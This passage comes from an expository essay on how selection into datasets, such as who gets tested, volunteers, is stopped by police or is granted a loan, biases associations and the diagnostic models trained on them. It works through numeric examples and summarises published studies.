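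The remaining patients are older (69.1 years on average, up from 64.6) and more severely ill. The share of White patients rises from 78.0 to 85.3 percent. The requirement keeps 7.0 percent of White patients, 5.6 percent of African American patients and 1.7 percent of Hispanic patients. Some of this gap may come from differences between hospitals, since the requirement excludes almost all patients at a hospital that rarely records troponin. These data also cover race, not class.

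Their second example does include insurance, which is closer to class. It begins with 94,458 stays in intensive care at one Boston hospital and keeps only each patient's first stay. The share with private insurance rises from 26.0 to 28.2 percent, but this step removes repeat stays, not people. The next step drops 4,006 patients who had no creatinine result (a measure of kidney function) or stayed less than 12 hours. About 19 percent of the dropped patients died in intensive care, compared with 7 percent of those who remained. Yet the share with private insurance hardly changes, from 28.2 to 28.3 percent, nor does the share with Medicaid (American public insurance for people with low incomes), from 14.3 to 14.2 percent.

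This exclusion depends strongly on the outcome but, on average, barely on insurance. If insurance also made no difference to exclusion among those who died or among those who survived, the odds ratio between insurance and death would stay the same, as in a case-control study. The published figures do not give insurance separately for the two groups.

Ueland, Basnet and colleagues (2026) give the clearest demonstration of the bias in modern records in *Leveraging electronic health record data to evidence collider stratification bias*. They studied tears of the rotator cuff, the tendons around the shoulder joint, in the records of a medical centre in Tennessee. Doctors usually confirm a tear with a scan. Requiring a scan from the comparison group as well helps to rule out tears, but it also selects people whose shoulders hurt, because that is why people have shoulder scans. Those without a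 tear often have some other shoulder problem, and diabetes is associated with several such problems.

Ueland and colleagues tested whether this matters by comparing patients who had tears with two control groups, one restricted to people who had been scanned and one without that restriction. In the scanned group, 54 percent had an earlier shoulder injury and 4 percent had type 1 diabetes, against 7 percent and 1 percent in the unrestricted group. With the unrestricted controls, people with type 1 diabetes had about twice the odds of a tear. When both patients and controls had to have been scanned, the odds ratio fell to 0.90, with a confidence interval from 0.70 to 1.14.

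Dropping the many patients with no recorded body mass index, another common exclusion, made the problem worse. The odds ratio in the scanned group fell to 0.76, with an interval from 0.59 to 0.98, so diabetes now seemed to protect the shoulder. Requiring genetic data as well lowered the ratio to 0.60. Filling in the missing body mass index by statistical estimation largely undid the effect of dropping those patients, but it could not undo the effect of requiring a scan.

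The scan requirement alone removed the association, and the apparent protection became statistically clear only after a second exclusion. The bias also depended on the exposure. Obesity was about equally common in both control groups, and a five-unit increase in body mass index was associated with 10 percent higher odds of a tear in every version of the analysis.

The true odds ratio for diabetes is still unknown. Controls selected without a scan had visited the medical centre on about 11 days on average, compared with 39 days for scanned controls and 28 to 48 days for the groups with tears. People with few visits give doctors fewer chances to record diabetes, so using them as the comparison group may exaggerate the link between diabetes and tears. The researchers could not reliably obtain socioeconomic status from the records, so the study shows that the mechanism operates in real data but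 does not show that class drives it.

### Volunteers in research cohorts

People choose whether to join large research cohorts, which creates a different form of selection. UK Biobank, a health database of about 500,000 middle-aged and older people, invited some 9 million and recruited about 5 percent of them. Munafò and colleagues report that 11 percent of participants smoked, compared with 19 percent of the general population, and that 17 percent had no educational qualifications, compared with 25 percent. *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* compared participants with a representative health survey and also found that older people, non-smokers and people with more education were especially likely to take part.

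Selection continues after recruitment. Munafò and colleagues examined a British birth cohort that initially included 75 percent of eligible pregnancies. Heavier mothers were less likely to remain in the study, and among mothers who smoked, the odds of remaining fell by about 3 percent for each additional daily cigarette.

van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024), in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, could measure how such selection changes associations, because the British census covers nearly everyone. They took census records of people with the ages and places of residence that UK Biobank had targeted. In the census, 9.3 percent reported poor health and 74 percent owned their home. Among the volunteers, the figures were 4.4 and 90 percent.

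Every association tested differed between the two sources. In the census, people born before 1950 were about 5 percentage points more likely than younger people to report poor health, but among the volunteers they were slightly less likely to. People in poor health were 50 percentage points less likely to have paid work in the census, but only 30 points less likely among the volunteers.

These last figures are enough to calculate participation for all four combinations of work and health. The share of people in poor health, the share in paid work and the difference in employment between the two health groups determine how many people fall into each combination. The table compares the volunteers with the census and scales the result to the overall participation rate of 5.5 percent.

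| Health and work | Share of the census group | Share of volunteers | Approximate participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor health, paid work | 1.4% | 1.3% | 4.9% |
| Poor health, no paid work | 7.9% | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| Better health, paid work | 59.5% | 56.6% | 5.2% |
| Better health, no paid work | 31.2% | 39.0% | 6.9% |

Among people in poor health, those with a job were more than twice as likely to take part as those without. Among everyone else, people with a job were somewhat less likely to take part. The selection factor is about 3, so volunteering makes the negative association between work and poor health look much weaker than it is.

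Employment is a poor measure of class, however. Many of the people without paid work were retired, and retired people volunteered in large numbers. Poor health can also cause people to lose their jobs, so employment and health are related for reasons other than selection.

van Alten and colleagues then gave each volunteer a weight, so that people of a kind that rarely took part counted for more. The weights removed 87 percent of the bias on average. When the researchers built them without the two variables whose association they were testing, they still removed about 69 percent. Weighting also changed a result that the census could not check. Before weighting, people who did no physical activity had 1.34 times the death rate of people who did more than 7.5 hours a week. After weighting, the ratio was 2.03. The price was a loss of precision: the weighted sample carried as much information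 as a representative sample of about a third of its size.

### COVID-19 tests and the four combinations

Covid-19 tests were scarce in the first months of the pandemic, so the people tested were a highly selected group. Griffith and colleagues found test data for only 1,410 of 486,967 UK Biobank participants in spring 2020. They compared tested participants with everyone else on 2,556 characteristics and found that 811 were associated with testing, including socioeconomic status, frailty and air pollution. But nobody knew which untested participants had the virus, so the researchers could not estimate how infection affected the chance of being tested, either overall or within a social class.

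They also describe an association that reversed depending on the group studied. Among users of a British symptom-tracking app, people who took ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood-pressure drug, were twice as likely to report symptoms that suggested COVID-19. Among users who had been tested, the drugs appeared slightly protective. Differences in who used the app and who got tested could explain the reversal.

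Later mass testing gave better information about class. *Evaluating social and spatial inequalities* covers Liverpool between November 2020 and January 2021, when the city offered rapid tests to people without symptoms. Overall, 43 percent of residents had a test, but only 32 percent did in the most deprived areas, and people there were more likely to test positive. *Who is accessing community lateral flow device testing and why* did not find this pattern in two other English areas, though it had less precise data on where people lived.

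The Liverpool result may mean that the virus was more common in deprived areas, or that residents there came forward mainly when they had reason to suspect infection. The first explanation seems more likely than it would for ordinary testing, because the programme was meant for people without symptoms. The test data alone cannot distinguish between the two.

Surveillance surveys also find infections among people who would not otherwise have had a test. In England, a comparison of these surveys with PCR test records suggests that infection raised the odds of having a test more in the most deprived populations than in the least deprived, by a factor of about 2.2 when the Delta variant was spreading and 2.7 during the first Omicron wave. Poorer people thus resembled the town's low-status residents, who seldom have a test unless they are ill. The test records would then make infection look more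 concentrated among deprived people than it was.

Of this evidence, only the English infection data and the comparison of UK Biobank with the census cover all four combinations. Selection shifted the association between high status and infection downwards in the English data, but shifted the association between paid work and poor health upwards in UK Biobank. Neither source concerns routine lab work, and the English figures depend on a statistical model.

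Without such information, a wide range of biases is possible. Griffith and colleagues examined this range for a reported protective effect of smoking against COVID-19. They assumed that smoking had no effect on infection and that smokers made up 27 percent of the population but only 5 percent of the sample, then varied how infection affected entry into the sample. In 40 percent of the combinations they tried, smoking appeared to either double or halve the odds of infection.

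To find the direction of the bias for a particular lab test, researchers would need to know how common the disease is among rich and poor people who never had the test. Roberts and colleagues used household surveys that gave the equivalent information for pairs of diseases. In a similar survey for class, researchers would have to examine participants for the disease, because people who haven't been tested may not know they have it.

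## What a diagnostic model learns from selected patients

A diagnostic model trained on the town's 25,000 tested people will overstate the risk of disease in the town as a whole, and more so for people of low status. Applying the reasoning behind the odds-ratio rule to people with the same lab results gives the size of the error.

Assume that entry into the dataset depends only on disease and class. Selection then multiplies the odds of disease by the factor from that rule, s11/s10 for high status and s01/s00 for low. A flexible model with enough data learns the odds in the dataset, so for each class:

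learned log-odds = true log-odds + log(chance of entry if ill / chance of entry if well)

The added term depends on class but not on lab results. In the town it is log(0.8/0.3), or 0.98, for high status and log(0.6/0.1), or 1.79, for low status. A logistic regression with class among its inputs would still learn the correct weights for the lab values. But its predicted log-odds would be 0.81 lower for high-status people than for low-status people with the same results, when the true difference is zero. If symptoms or lab values also affected entry directly, the added term would vary from patient to patient.

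Suppose the lab work includes a marker that is positive in 80 percent of ill people and 10 percent of healthy people, in both classes. If the clinic tested the whole town, 8,000 ill and 9,000 healthy people would test positive, so the risk of illness after a positive result would be 47.1 percent. Among the low-status people in the clinic's data, only 2,400 ill and 450 healthy people test positive, so the model learns a risk of 84.2 percent for that group.

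| Marker | True risk in the town, either class | Learned risk, high status | Learned risk, low status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 47.1% | 70.3% | 84.2% |
| Negative | 2.4% | 6.2% | 12.9% |

The learned risks are correct for people who would have had a test anyway. If the clinic uses the model more widely, for example by testing everyone who walks in, the model overestimates the risk for the added patients with a positive marker. Their actual risk is 20.3 percent for high status and 28.3 percent for low status, but the model predicts 70.3 and 84.2 percent.

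### Treatment, further tests and rationed care

Who is worse off depends on what doctors do with the prediction. Suppose the clinic tests the whole town and prescribes a drug whenever the predicted risk is above 75 percent. All 8,500 low-status people with a positive marker get the drug, although 4,500 of them are healthy. High-status people with the same result do not get it. If the drug has serious side effects, the error harms low-status people. With a threshold of 60 percent, the clinic would overtreat both classes.

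After a negative result, doctors might order a biopsy if the predicted risk is still above 10 percent. The model predicts a risk of 12.9 percent for low-status people with a negative result, so all 41,500 of them would have a biopsy, which could find the 1,000 ill people whom the marker missed. Another 1,000 ill high-status people would go home without one. The true risk in both classes is 2.4 percent, so nobody should have the biopsy under the clinic's 10 percent threshold. The extra biopsies burden low-status people if the procedure is painful or risky, but give them an advantage if it is harmless.

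When places are rationed, the error harms high-status people. If a specialist has 8,500 places and takes patients in order of predicted risk, low-status people with a positive marker fill them all. The 8,500 high-status people with a positive marker have to wait, although 4,000 of them are ill. The specialist would see about as many ill people if the places were divided equally between the two groups, so the clinic's overall figures would not show the problem.

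### Why deleting class does not suffice

If developers left class out and used the marker as the only input, the model would learn a risk of 75.7 percent after a positive result and 8.0 percent after a negative one. These figures are the same for both classes but still too high, because 28 percent of the tested people are ill, compared with 10 percent of the town.

Even this equality disappears if another input is correlated with class. Suppose that 80 percent of low-status people and 20 percent of high-status people have a low level of some vitamin, which has nothing to do with the disease. Among people with a positive marker, a model that uses both lab values learns a risk of 80.3 percent if the vitamin level is low and 72.2 percent if it is normal. In the town, the risk is 47.1 percent either way. The model's 8.1-point gap arises because the vitamin level is a proxy for class, and it is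 more than half the size of the original 14-point gap.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula. A model without class as an input learns an average of the risks for each class, weighted by how likely each class is given the other inputs. In the records, 71 percent of people with a positive marker and a low vitamin level are of low status, so the risk the model learns for them is close to the low-status figure. With enough features like these, the inputs identify a person's class almost with certainty, and the model behaves as if class were an input. In the paper's simulations, adding each person's group as an input made almost no difference when the other inputs already separated the groups.

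Medical data can reveal class in unexpected places. Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, predicted patients' type of insurance from X-rays that showed no disease. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random member of one group than to a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models reached about 0.70 in one collection of X-rays and 0.68 in another, and age, race and sex probably did not explain the result. These predictions are far from certain, but a hospital model usually has many other inputs that could improve them. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, found that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

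### Why a test set from the same records hides the error

Developers normally hold back part of their data to check a model's predictions. In the town, this check would not reveal the error. Of the low-status people in the records who have a positive marker, 84.2 percent are ill, exactly as the model predicts. Checking each class separately doesn't help, because the predictions match the records in both.

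Among the tested people, a model that gives the true risks would look worse than the one that learned from the records, with an average squared error of 0.132 compared with 0.104. In the whole town, the correct model does better, with an error of 0.062 compared with 0.083. A developer who chose between them using held-out records would therefore pick the wrong one.

Pfohl and colleagues show that the effect of selection on a model depends on what affects entry into the records. If only class or only the model's other inputs affect entry, the best possible model for the records remains correct in the full population, provided class is an input. If only disease affects entry, the predictions are too high or too low, but the same prediction still means the same risk in each group. If both disease and class affect entry, a prediction of 70 percent can mean different true risks in different groups.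 Developers can't detect this from the records unless they already know how people got into them.

Data from other hospitals may not solve the problem either, since those hospitals also choose whom to test. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) examines whether analysts can separate patients' physiology from the process that decides who gets measured, and finds limits on what they can learn from records. Testing every patient removes the effect of doctors' choices, but comparing hospitals still requires further conditions, such as a test that captures everything in the body that matters for the outcome and that every hospital runs the same way.

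### Recording untested people as healthy

Many developers keep untested people in the data and label them healthy. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) describes this practice in models of sepsis and infections caught in hospital. Some definitions of sepsis require a laboratory test, so under them a patient who was never tested counts as not having sepsis. Developers also worry that a model trained only on tested patients would apply to few others.

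In the town, this practice reverses the apparent link between class and disease. The records now contain all 100,000 people, but only the 7,000 ill people who had a test count as ill. The apparent rate of disease is therefore 8 percent for high-status people (4,000 of 50,000) and 6 percent for low-status people (3,000 of 50,000). With the same testing pattern, dropping the untested people gave rates of 22.9 percent for high-status people and 40 percent for low-status people.

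To compare predictions, suppose that everyone gives a cheap blood sample for the marker, and that the 80, 30, 60 and 10 percent chances apply to a separate test that settles the diagnosis. After a positive marker, the model learns a risk of 37.6 percent for high-status people and 28.2 percent for low-status people. Each figure is the true risk of 47.1 percent multiplied by the chance that an ill person of that class gets the test. The testing rate among healthy people no longer affects the result, because they are labeled healthy whether or not they have the test.

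In this case, low-status people lose out when doctors ration care, and a rule of treating everyone with a predicted risk above 35 percent would reach only high-status people. A model that understates risk can also prolong the problem. Chang and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which doctors test a group less because the model predicts low risk for it, leaving even fewer recorded cases to train the next model.

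Dropping untested people and recording them as healthy don't always give opposite results. If high status mainly helps ill people get tested, as in the earlier pattern with testing chances of 90, 12, 45 and 10 percent, high-status people look sicker either way. Dropping the untested gives illness rates of 45.5 percent for high-status people and 33.3 percent for low-status people, and recording them as healthy gives 9 and 4.5 percent.

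When the recorded label is wrong in this systematic way, extra information can make a model worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that leaving out a feature improves predictions of the true outcome if, given the other inputs, the feature is related to the recorded label but not to the true outcome. The same holds, under an additional assumption, if the two relations have opposite signs. Class meets the first condition in the town because it helps predict who has a recorded diagnosis but not who is ill. Leaving it out would therefore make the model slightly worse at predicting the records and slightly better at predicting the disease. As with the tested-only model, this works only if no other input reveals class.

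### Experiments on disparate censorship

Chang and colleagues use the term disparate censorship when groups are tested at different rates and untested people count as healthy in the data. They use undertesting when one group is tested less often than another among people with the same risk. A group can have fewer tests because fewer of its members need one, so disparate censorship doesn't prove undertesting.

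Undertesting does not always make a model perform worse for one group. If both groups have the same distribution of features and the same risk for any given set of features, the model can't distinguish them and performs equally well for both. The more interesting case is when one group has a higher risk because its features differ.

They simulated this case with two equally large groups and ten features per patient. A patient was ill if a score calculated from the features reached 5. In the low-risk group, every ill patient was tested. In the high-risk group, the researchers raised the score needed for a test in steps from 5 to 7, though patients below it still had a small chance of being tested. As this threshold rose, more ill patients were labelled healthy in the training data. The researchers then compared the model's predictions with each patient's true state.

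As undertesting of the high-risk group increased, the difference between the groups' AUCs grew. How well the model ranked an ill patient from one group above a healthy patient from the other also came to depend more on which group the ill patient was in. When the researchers undertested the low-risk group instead, the AUCs never differed by more than 0.01, even when the data missed nearly all of that group's ill patients. The high-risk group contains most of the ill patients, so missing its cases damages the training data more. This is worrying because poor people often have both higher risks and less access to tests.

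In another simulation, the features that indicated disease differed between the groups. The gap in the model's performance between the groups grew as one group's signs of disease became less like the signs that led to a test. Something similar could happen if doctors decide whom to test for heart disease by symptoms typical of men.

*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) then tried to reduce the damage. Its method first trains a model on tested people and estimates everyone's chance of being tested. It then replaces each untested person's "healthy" label with a provisional probability of disease and retrains the model on these probabilities. During retraining, it lowers the predicted risk most for untested people who were likely to be tested. It repeats the relabeling and retraining until the predictions settle.

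One study simulated 60,000 people and used a third of them for training. One group was half as likely to be ill as the other but twice as likely to be tested, and a quarter of all people had a test. The study repeated the simulation with different relations between features and disease. Recording untested people as healthy gave a median AUC of 0.657, compared with 0.787 for the new method and 0.815 for training only on tested people. However, the tested-only model was less reliable, with an AUC of 0.623 in its worst simulation, compared with 0.768 for the new method.

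The new method also performed more equally across the groups. At the same false positive rate, the groups' true positive rates differed by 0.03 on average in the median simulation. The largest such difference was 0.060 for the new method and 0.083 for the tested-only model.

The good result for tested-only training does not apply to the town. Chang and Wiens assume that testing depends on a patient's recorded features and group, and that illness has no further influence on it. Tested and untested people with the same features and group are then equally likely to be ill, so a model can learn the correct risks from the tested ones. In the lab example, illness raises the chance of a test even among people with the same recorded features, perhaps because ill people have symptoms that no one recorded. Dropping untested people then produces the shift in log-odds.

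Chang and Wiens also used real records of 5,301 Black and White intensive care patients. The task was to predict from 13 features in the first three hours whether a patient would develop sepsis within the next eight hours. About 90 percent of the patients had received a blood culture, so the researchers treated the recorded diagnoses as true. They then hid some of the diagnoses by simulating different testing policies, based on a score that doctors use to find patients at risk of sepsis.

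When one group was 1.5 times as likely to be tested as the other, the new method had a median AUC of 0.620, compared with 0.593 for the best alternative and 0.633 for a model trained on the full diagnoses. Three of the eight alternatives had a smaller median difference between the groups than the new method did.

With this method, a model thus learned most of what it would have learned from the hidden diagnoses, but even a model trained on all the diagnoses made only weak predictions. The simulated policies were also designed to meet the method's main assumption, so the experiment can't show how well the method works when doctors respond to signs of illness missing from the data.

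### Models trained on real health records

In ordinary health records, a missing diagnosis usually counts as no disease, so we would expect models trained on them to understate risk for people with poor access to care. Zink, Luan and Chen (2024), in *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, tested this with 134,513 participants in All of Us, an American research programme. They linked participants' health records to a survey that asked about their illnesses and whether they had delayed care or struggled to afford it in the past year.

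For 29 of 37 conditions, the records missed a larger share of self-reported cases among people with access problems than among everyone else. For high blood pressure, the shares were 47 percent and 41 percent. Across all conditions, poor access lowered the chance that a reported illness was in the records by an average of only about 1 percent.

Zink and colleagues then trained a model to predict who would be newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes within two years. It identified 66.4 percent of the new cases among people with good access, 58.2 percent among those who struggled to afford care and 57.0 percent among those who had delayed it. The AUCs did not differ significantly between the groups. We would expect this if the model ranked people well within each group but gave systematically lower risks to those with poor access, so that fewer of them passed the common threshold.

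The gap has other possible causes. People with poor access were younger on average, which would also lower their predicted risk. Only about 310 of the 52,046 people in this analysis (0.6 percent) developed diabetes, so the gap could be due to a dozen or so patients in each group. But when the researchers added self-reported illnesses, the model found 69.4 percent of cases among those who struggled to afford care, which suggests that missing information caused at least part of the problem. The test may also understate the problem, because the researchers counted people with undiagnosed diabetes as healthy when they judged the predictions.

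Other studies have had similar results, with exceptions. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* describes models of childhood asthma whose error rate was 1.35 times as high for the poorest quarter of children as for better-off children. Relevant records were missing for 41 percent of the poorer children and 24 percent of the others. The review also covers a model of social risk that performed about equally well across racial and ethnic groups.

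*Correcting historical bias in machine learning predictions of healthcare utilization in India* used a survey of 55,698 older adults to predict how much care people would use. It compared models trained on everyone with models trained only on people who reported no unmet need for care. The latter predicted 8.9 percent more outpatient care and 9.6 percent more inpatient care, with especially large differences for lower-income groups. A health service that planned from the models trained on everyone could mistake poor people's low use of care for low need. But people without unmet need are also a selected group, so their use of care may not match what others would use if they could.

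Large pretrained models also learn from how records are produced. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* presents Delphi-2M, which has the same basic design as a large language model but predicts diseases instead of words. Its developers trained it on the histories of 402,799 UK Biobank participants. The histories combine hospital records, family doctors' records and participants' own reports, but not every source is available for every participant.

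For diseases that appear only in hospital records, Delphi-2M predicts rates that are on average ten times as high for people who already have another hospital record as for people who have none. For septicaemia, a severe blood infection that hospitals diagnose in 93 percent of cases, the predicted rate is eight times as high. Some of this difference makes medical sense, because people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but the developers conclude that part of it is an artefact of incomplete data. Someone whose hospital records are missing would then get a low predicted risk for reasons unrelated to their health.

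They also applied the model to Danish records without retraining it, and the average AUC fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. This is good evidence that much of what the model learned about the order and combination of diseases holds elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that the predicted risks are right, because the AUC measures only ranking and would not change if every risk were too high by the same factor.

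Hospital staff's actions can be almost as informative as the patient's measurements. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) cites research on about 42.9 million hospital stays that tested models using only administrative data and the activity of the care team. Without lab results, vital signs or doctors' notes, these models performed nearly as well as published models with full records. A model of this kind may work well once staff suspect that a patient is ill, but much less well before then. It would be least useful for patients whose illness staff tend to overlook.

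Language models could also affect who gets tested. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* describes an experiment in which researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and varied only the patient's social background. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and they more often recommended no further testing for low-income patients. The experiment doesn't show where the models learned this pattern. But if doctors followed such advice, class would have a stronger effect on who enters future medical datasets.

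## The same structure in policing, lending and education

A patient has a disease before anyone orders a test, so the disease can affect who enters a medical dataset. In other fields, the label often comes later than entry. A bank finds out whether a borrower repays only after it has made the loan, and police officers use force on people they have already stopped. Repayment and force can't affect decisions that came before them, so any link between them and entry must run through an earlier cause of both, such as a borrower's income or an officer's suspicion. Such a case may resemble the lab example more or less closely, depending on whether the data include that earlier cause.

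### Police stops and crime

Between 2003 and 2013, New York City police recorded about 5 million pedestrian stops under a policy called stop-and-frisk. The database leaves out everyone whom officers saw but did not stop. If officers stop Black people on weaker grounds than white people, race affects who is in the database.

Suppose a model uses these records to predict whether someone is carrying an illegal weapon. The weapon is there before the stop and can cause it, for instance by making a visible bulge. The label and the protected attribute then both affect entry into the dataset, as in the lab example.

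*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) cites an estimate that stops produced evidence of the suspected crime for 3.8 percent of white suspects and 2.5 percent of Black suspects, an odds ratio of 0.65. If offending was equally common among the Black and white people whom officers saw, the odds-ratio rule implies that being Black raised the chance of a stop by a factor about 1.5 times as large among innocent people as among guilty ones. A model trained on the stops would then wrongly predict that white people are more likely to be offenders. The stop records can't show whether offending was equally common.

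Entry into a dataset can also depend on causes of the label rather than the label itself. In *Consistent Range Approximation for Fair Predictive Modeling*, Zhu, Galhotra and colleagues (2023) draw a causal graph for police data on drug use. Officers patrol some postal districts more than others, and they respond to social and cultural traits related to race. The district affects income and jobs, which in turn affect drug use. Race and drug use are independent in the population but associated in the police data. In this graph, comparing people from the same district blocks the path between race and drug use, so a model that includes district as an input can avoid the spurious association.

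### Police stops and the use of force

Most research on stop-and-frisk concerns the use of force. Researchers want to find out whether race affects force directly, but the data include only stops. An officer's sense of threat can lead to both a stop and force, and the records don't capture it well. This creates the path race → stop ← sense of threat → force.

Suppose officers see 1,000 Black and 1,000 white pedestrians, and 100 people in each group pose a serious threat. Officers stop everyone who poses a threat, as well as 30 percent of the other Black pedestrians and 10 percent of the other white pedestrians. Regardless of race, they then use force on 40 percent of the stopped people who pose a threat and 10 percent of the rest.

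| | Black pedestrians | White pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Stops of people who pose a threat | 100 | 100 |
| Other stops | 270 | 90 |
| Uses of force | 67 | 49 |
| Uses of force per 100 stops | 18.1 | 25.8 |

The records make officers look harsher towards white people. Yet officers treat everyone they stop alike, and Black pedestrians experience more force in total.

Researchers could ask whether race changes what officers do after a stop, and here it does not. They could also ask how much of the force against Black people would not have happened if they had been white, including force after stops that a white person would have avoided. Here, that is 18 of the 67 cases. Comparing force rates among stopped people answers neither question correctly. Much of the dispute over Knox and colleagues' paper comes from the difference between the two questions.

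Knox and colleagues mainly ask how much of the force used against minorities would not have happened if the person had been white. Their correction needs an estimate of the share of minority stops that officers would not have made in that case. In the example, that share is 180 of 370, or 49 percent. The other 190 stops would have led to force at the white rate of 25.8 percent, which gives 49 cases instead of 67.

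The New York estimate uses a share of 32 percent for Black people, taken from earlier research that compared stops with previous arrests. The rates at which stops produced evidence imply a similar share, of at least 34 percent. Police used force against Black and Hispanic people 779,894 times in the period. A comparison that ignores discrimination in stops attributes about 10 percent of these cases to race, and correcting for that discrimination raises the figure to 39 percent. For handcuffing, the correction raises the estimated number of people affected from 10,000 to about 56,000.

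The 39 percent depends heavily on the assumed share of discriminatory stops. The uncorrected result implies that white people in the same stops would have experienced about 90 percent as much force. If 32 percent of the stops would not have happened to white people, that figure falls to 0.68 × 90, or about 61 percent, which leaves 39 percent of the force due to race.

An *Erratum* (2020) corrected the rate in the text at which officers pushed Hispanic suspects against a wall because of their ethnicity, from at least 26 per 1,000 stops to at least 22. A *Corrigendum* (2026) reported that one table had used a share of 35 percent for Black people instead of 32. Neither mistake changes the conclusions.

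The method also needs several assumptions:

- Every use of force appears in the records.
- Officers never stop a white person whom they would have let pass if that person had been Black or Hispanic.
- Given the recorded circumstances, officers meet people of different races in comparable situations.
- Stops that officers would make whatever the person's race involve at least as much force, on average, as discriminatory stops.

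The last assumption helps determine the direction of the bias, and it could fail if officers who discriminate more in stops are also more violent. Suppose each of two groups of officers sees 1,000 Black and 1,000 white pedestrians. Aggressive officers stop 20 percent of the Black pedestrians and 5 percent of the white ones, and use force in half of their stops. The other officers stop 30 percent of both groups and use force in a tenth of their stops. Officers then use force in 26 percent of stops of Black people and 16 percent of stops of white people, although each officer treats Black and white people the same once he has stopped them. The records therefore exaggerate discrimination after the stop. As in the lab example, the sign of the bias depends on which group's chance of entry rises by the larger factor.

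### Replies and later estimates

In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers can sometimes measure discrimination after entry even if entry itself was discriminatory. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads a report on an arrested person and decides whether to bring charges. If researchers have the same report, they can compare cases with the same recorded facts, which blocks the path from race through arrest to the charge.

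The condition, called subset ignorability, is that among arrested people with the same recorded facts, Black and white people's cases would lead to the same decisions, on average, if prosecutors believed everyone was of the same race. It fails if, for example, prosecutors also use witness statements that researchers don't have, and such statements are more common in white people's cases.

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, responded by formally analyzing this condition and again warned that selected records can lead to severe underestimates of discrimination. They had already rejected a similar assumption for police stops in their original paper, because an officer's suspicion affects both the decision to stop someone and the use of force. Officers' written accounts are a poor substitute for measuring that suspicion, since officers have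 legal reasons to distort them.

Each side has a good argument for its own example. A prosecutor who works from a file may know little that isn't in it, whereas an officer on the street sees much that is never recorded. But even if subset ignorability holds, the estimate leaves out the harm from discriminatory arrests.

Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, include that harm by comparing the risk of force per encounter instead of per stop. They multiply the ratio of force rates among stopped people by a correction factor, which is the odds that a stopped person belongs to the minority divided by the same odds for a person police encounter. If the minority makes up 80 percent of stops but 25 percent of encounters, the factor is 12.

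Among people stopped in New York, the risk of force was 1.29 times as high for Black people as for white people. After correction, it was between 13.6 and 32.3 times as high, depending on the survey used to represent the people police encounter. These corrected ratios are far above the one implied by Knox and colleagues' figure of 39 percent, which is about 1.6 for Black and Hispanic people together.

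The difference comes largely from the comparison population. The surveys describe residents of the New York area or the whole country, not the people officers see on patrol. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, they encounter more Black people than the surveys suggest, and the correction is too large. Zhao and colleagues call the surveys crude approximations. Their figures are good evidence that the correction can be large, but they don't reliably show how large it is.

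*Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force* (Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst, 2025) studies arrests rather than stops, and uses differences between officers in Chicago and Seattle instead of outside surveys. Black people make up 56 percent of those arrested, but a smaller share of those arrested by the officers who make the most arrests per shift. If these officers arrest everyone whom any colleague would arrest, the people they arrest are representative of all potential arrestees. On that assumption, about 49 percent of potential arrestees are Black.

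Officers used force in 2.3 percent of arrests of non-Black people, and the rate for Black people was 0.55 percentage points higher. Correcting for selection doubles the gap to 1.1 points. The risk for Black people is then about 1.6 times that for non-Black people, as in New York, though the match may be a coincidence because the cities and the ways people enter the data differ. About 70 percent of the corrected gap remains among people of the same sex and age suspected of the same type of offence.

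The method assumes that officers on the same assignment face the same potential arrests. The data passed a joint test of this assumption and the one about the most active officers, but that doesn't prove either is true.

Even after a correct adjustment for discriminatory stops, a comparison of police force by race could still be biased, because officers who are quick to use force may also patrol blocks where more Black people live. Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026), in *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions*, examined both problems together for New York stops of males aged 17 to 26. They assumed that 34 percent of minority stops were discriminatory and compared stops in similar places at similar times.

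The evidence of discrimination in the use of force stopped being statistically significant once the odds of encountering a minority civilian could differ by a factor of 1.33 within the same setting. That is the difference between a 50 percent and a 57 percent chance. Census data suggest that local populations varied enough to allow such a difference for 77 percent of encounters. It is unknown whether officers' patrols differed this much, and Leavitt and colleagues stress that their result is not evidence that officers treated everyone equally. However, the result means that the New York estimates depend on more than the share of discriminatory stops.

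### Loans

A lender knows whether borrowers repay only for loans it has granted. Anthis and Veitch use loans as an example of what they call selection on predictors, in which entry into the dataset depends on the model's features and the protected attribute. They pair this structure with calibration across groups instead of equalized odds.

Suppose 1,000 people of high status and 1,000 of low status apply for a loan. In each class, half have a good credit record and half a poor one. In both classes, 95 percent of those with a good record and 80 percent of those with a poor one would repay a loan. The bank lends to everyone with a good record, and to 60 percent of high-status applicants and 20 percent of low-status applicants with a poor one.

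High-status people then receive 800 loans and repay 89.4 percent of them. Low-status people receive 600 and repay 92.5 percent. Low-status borrowers look more reliable because the bank turned away more of the low-status applicants with poor records.

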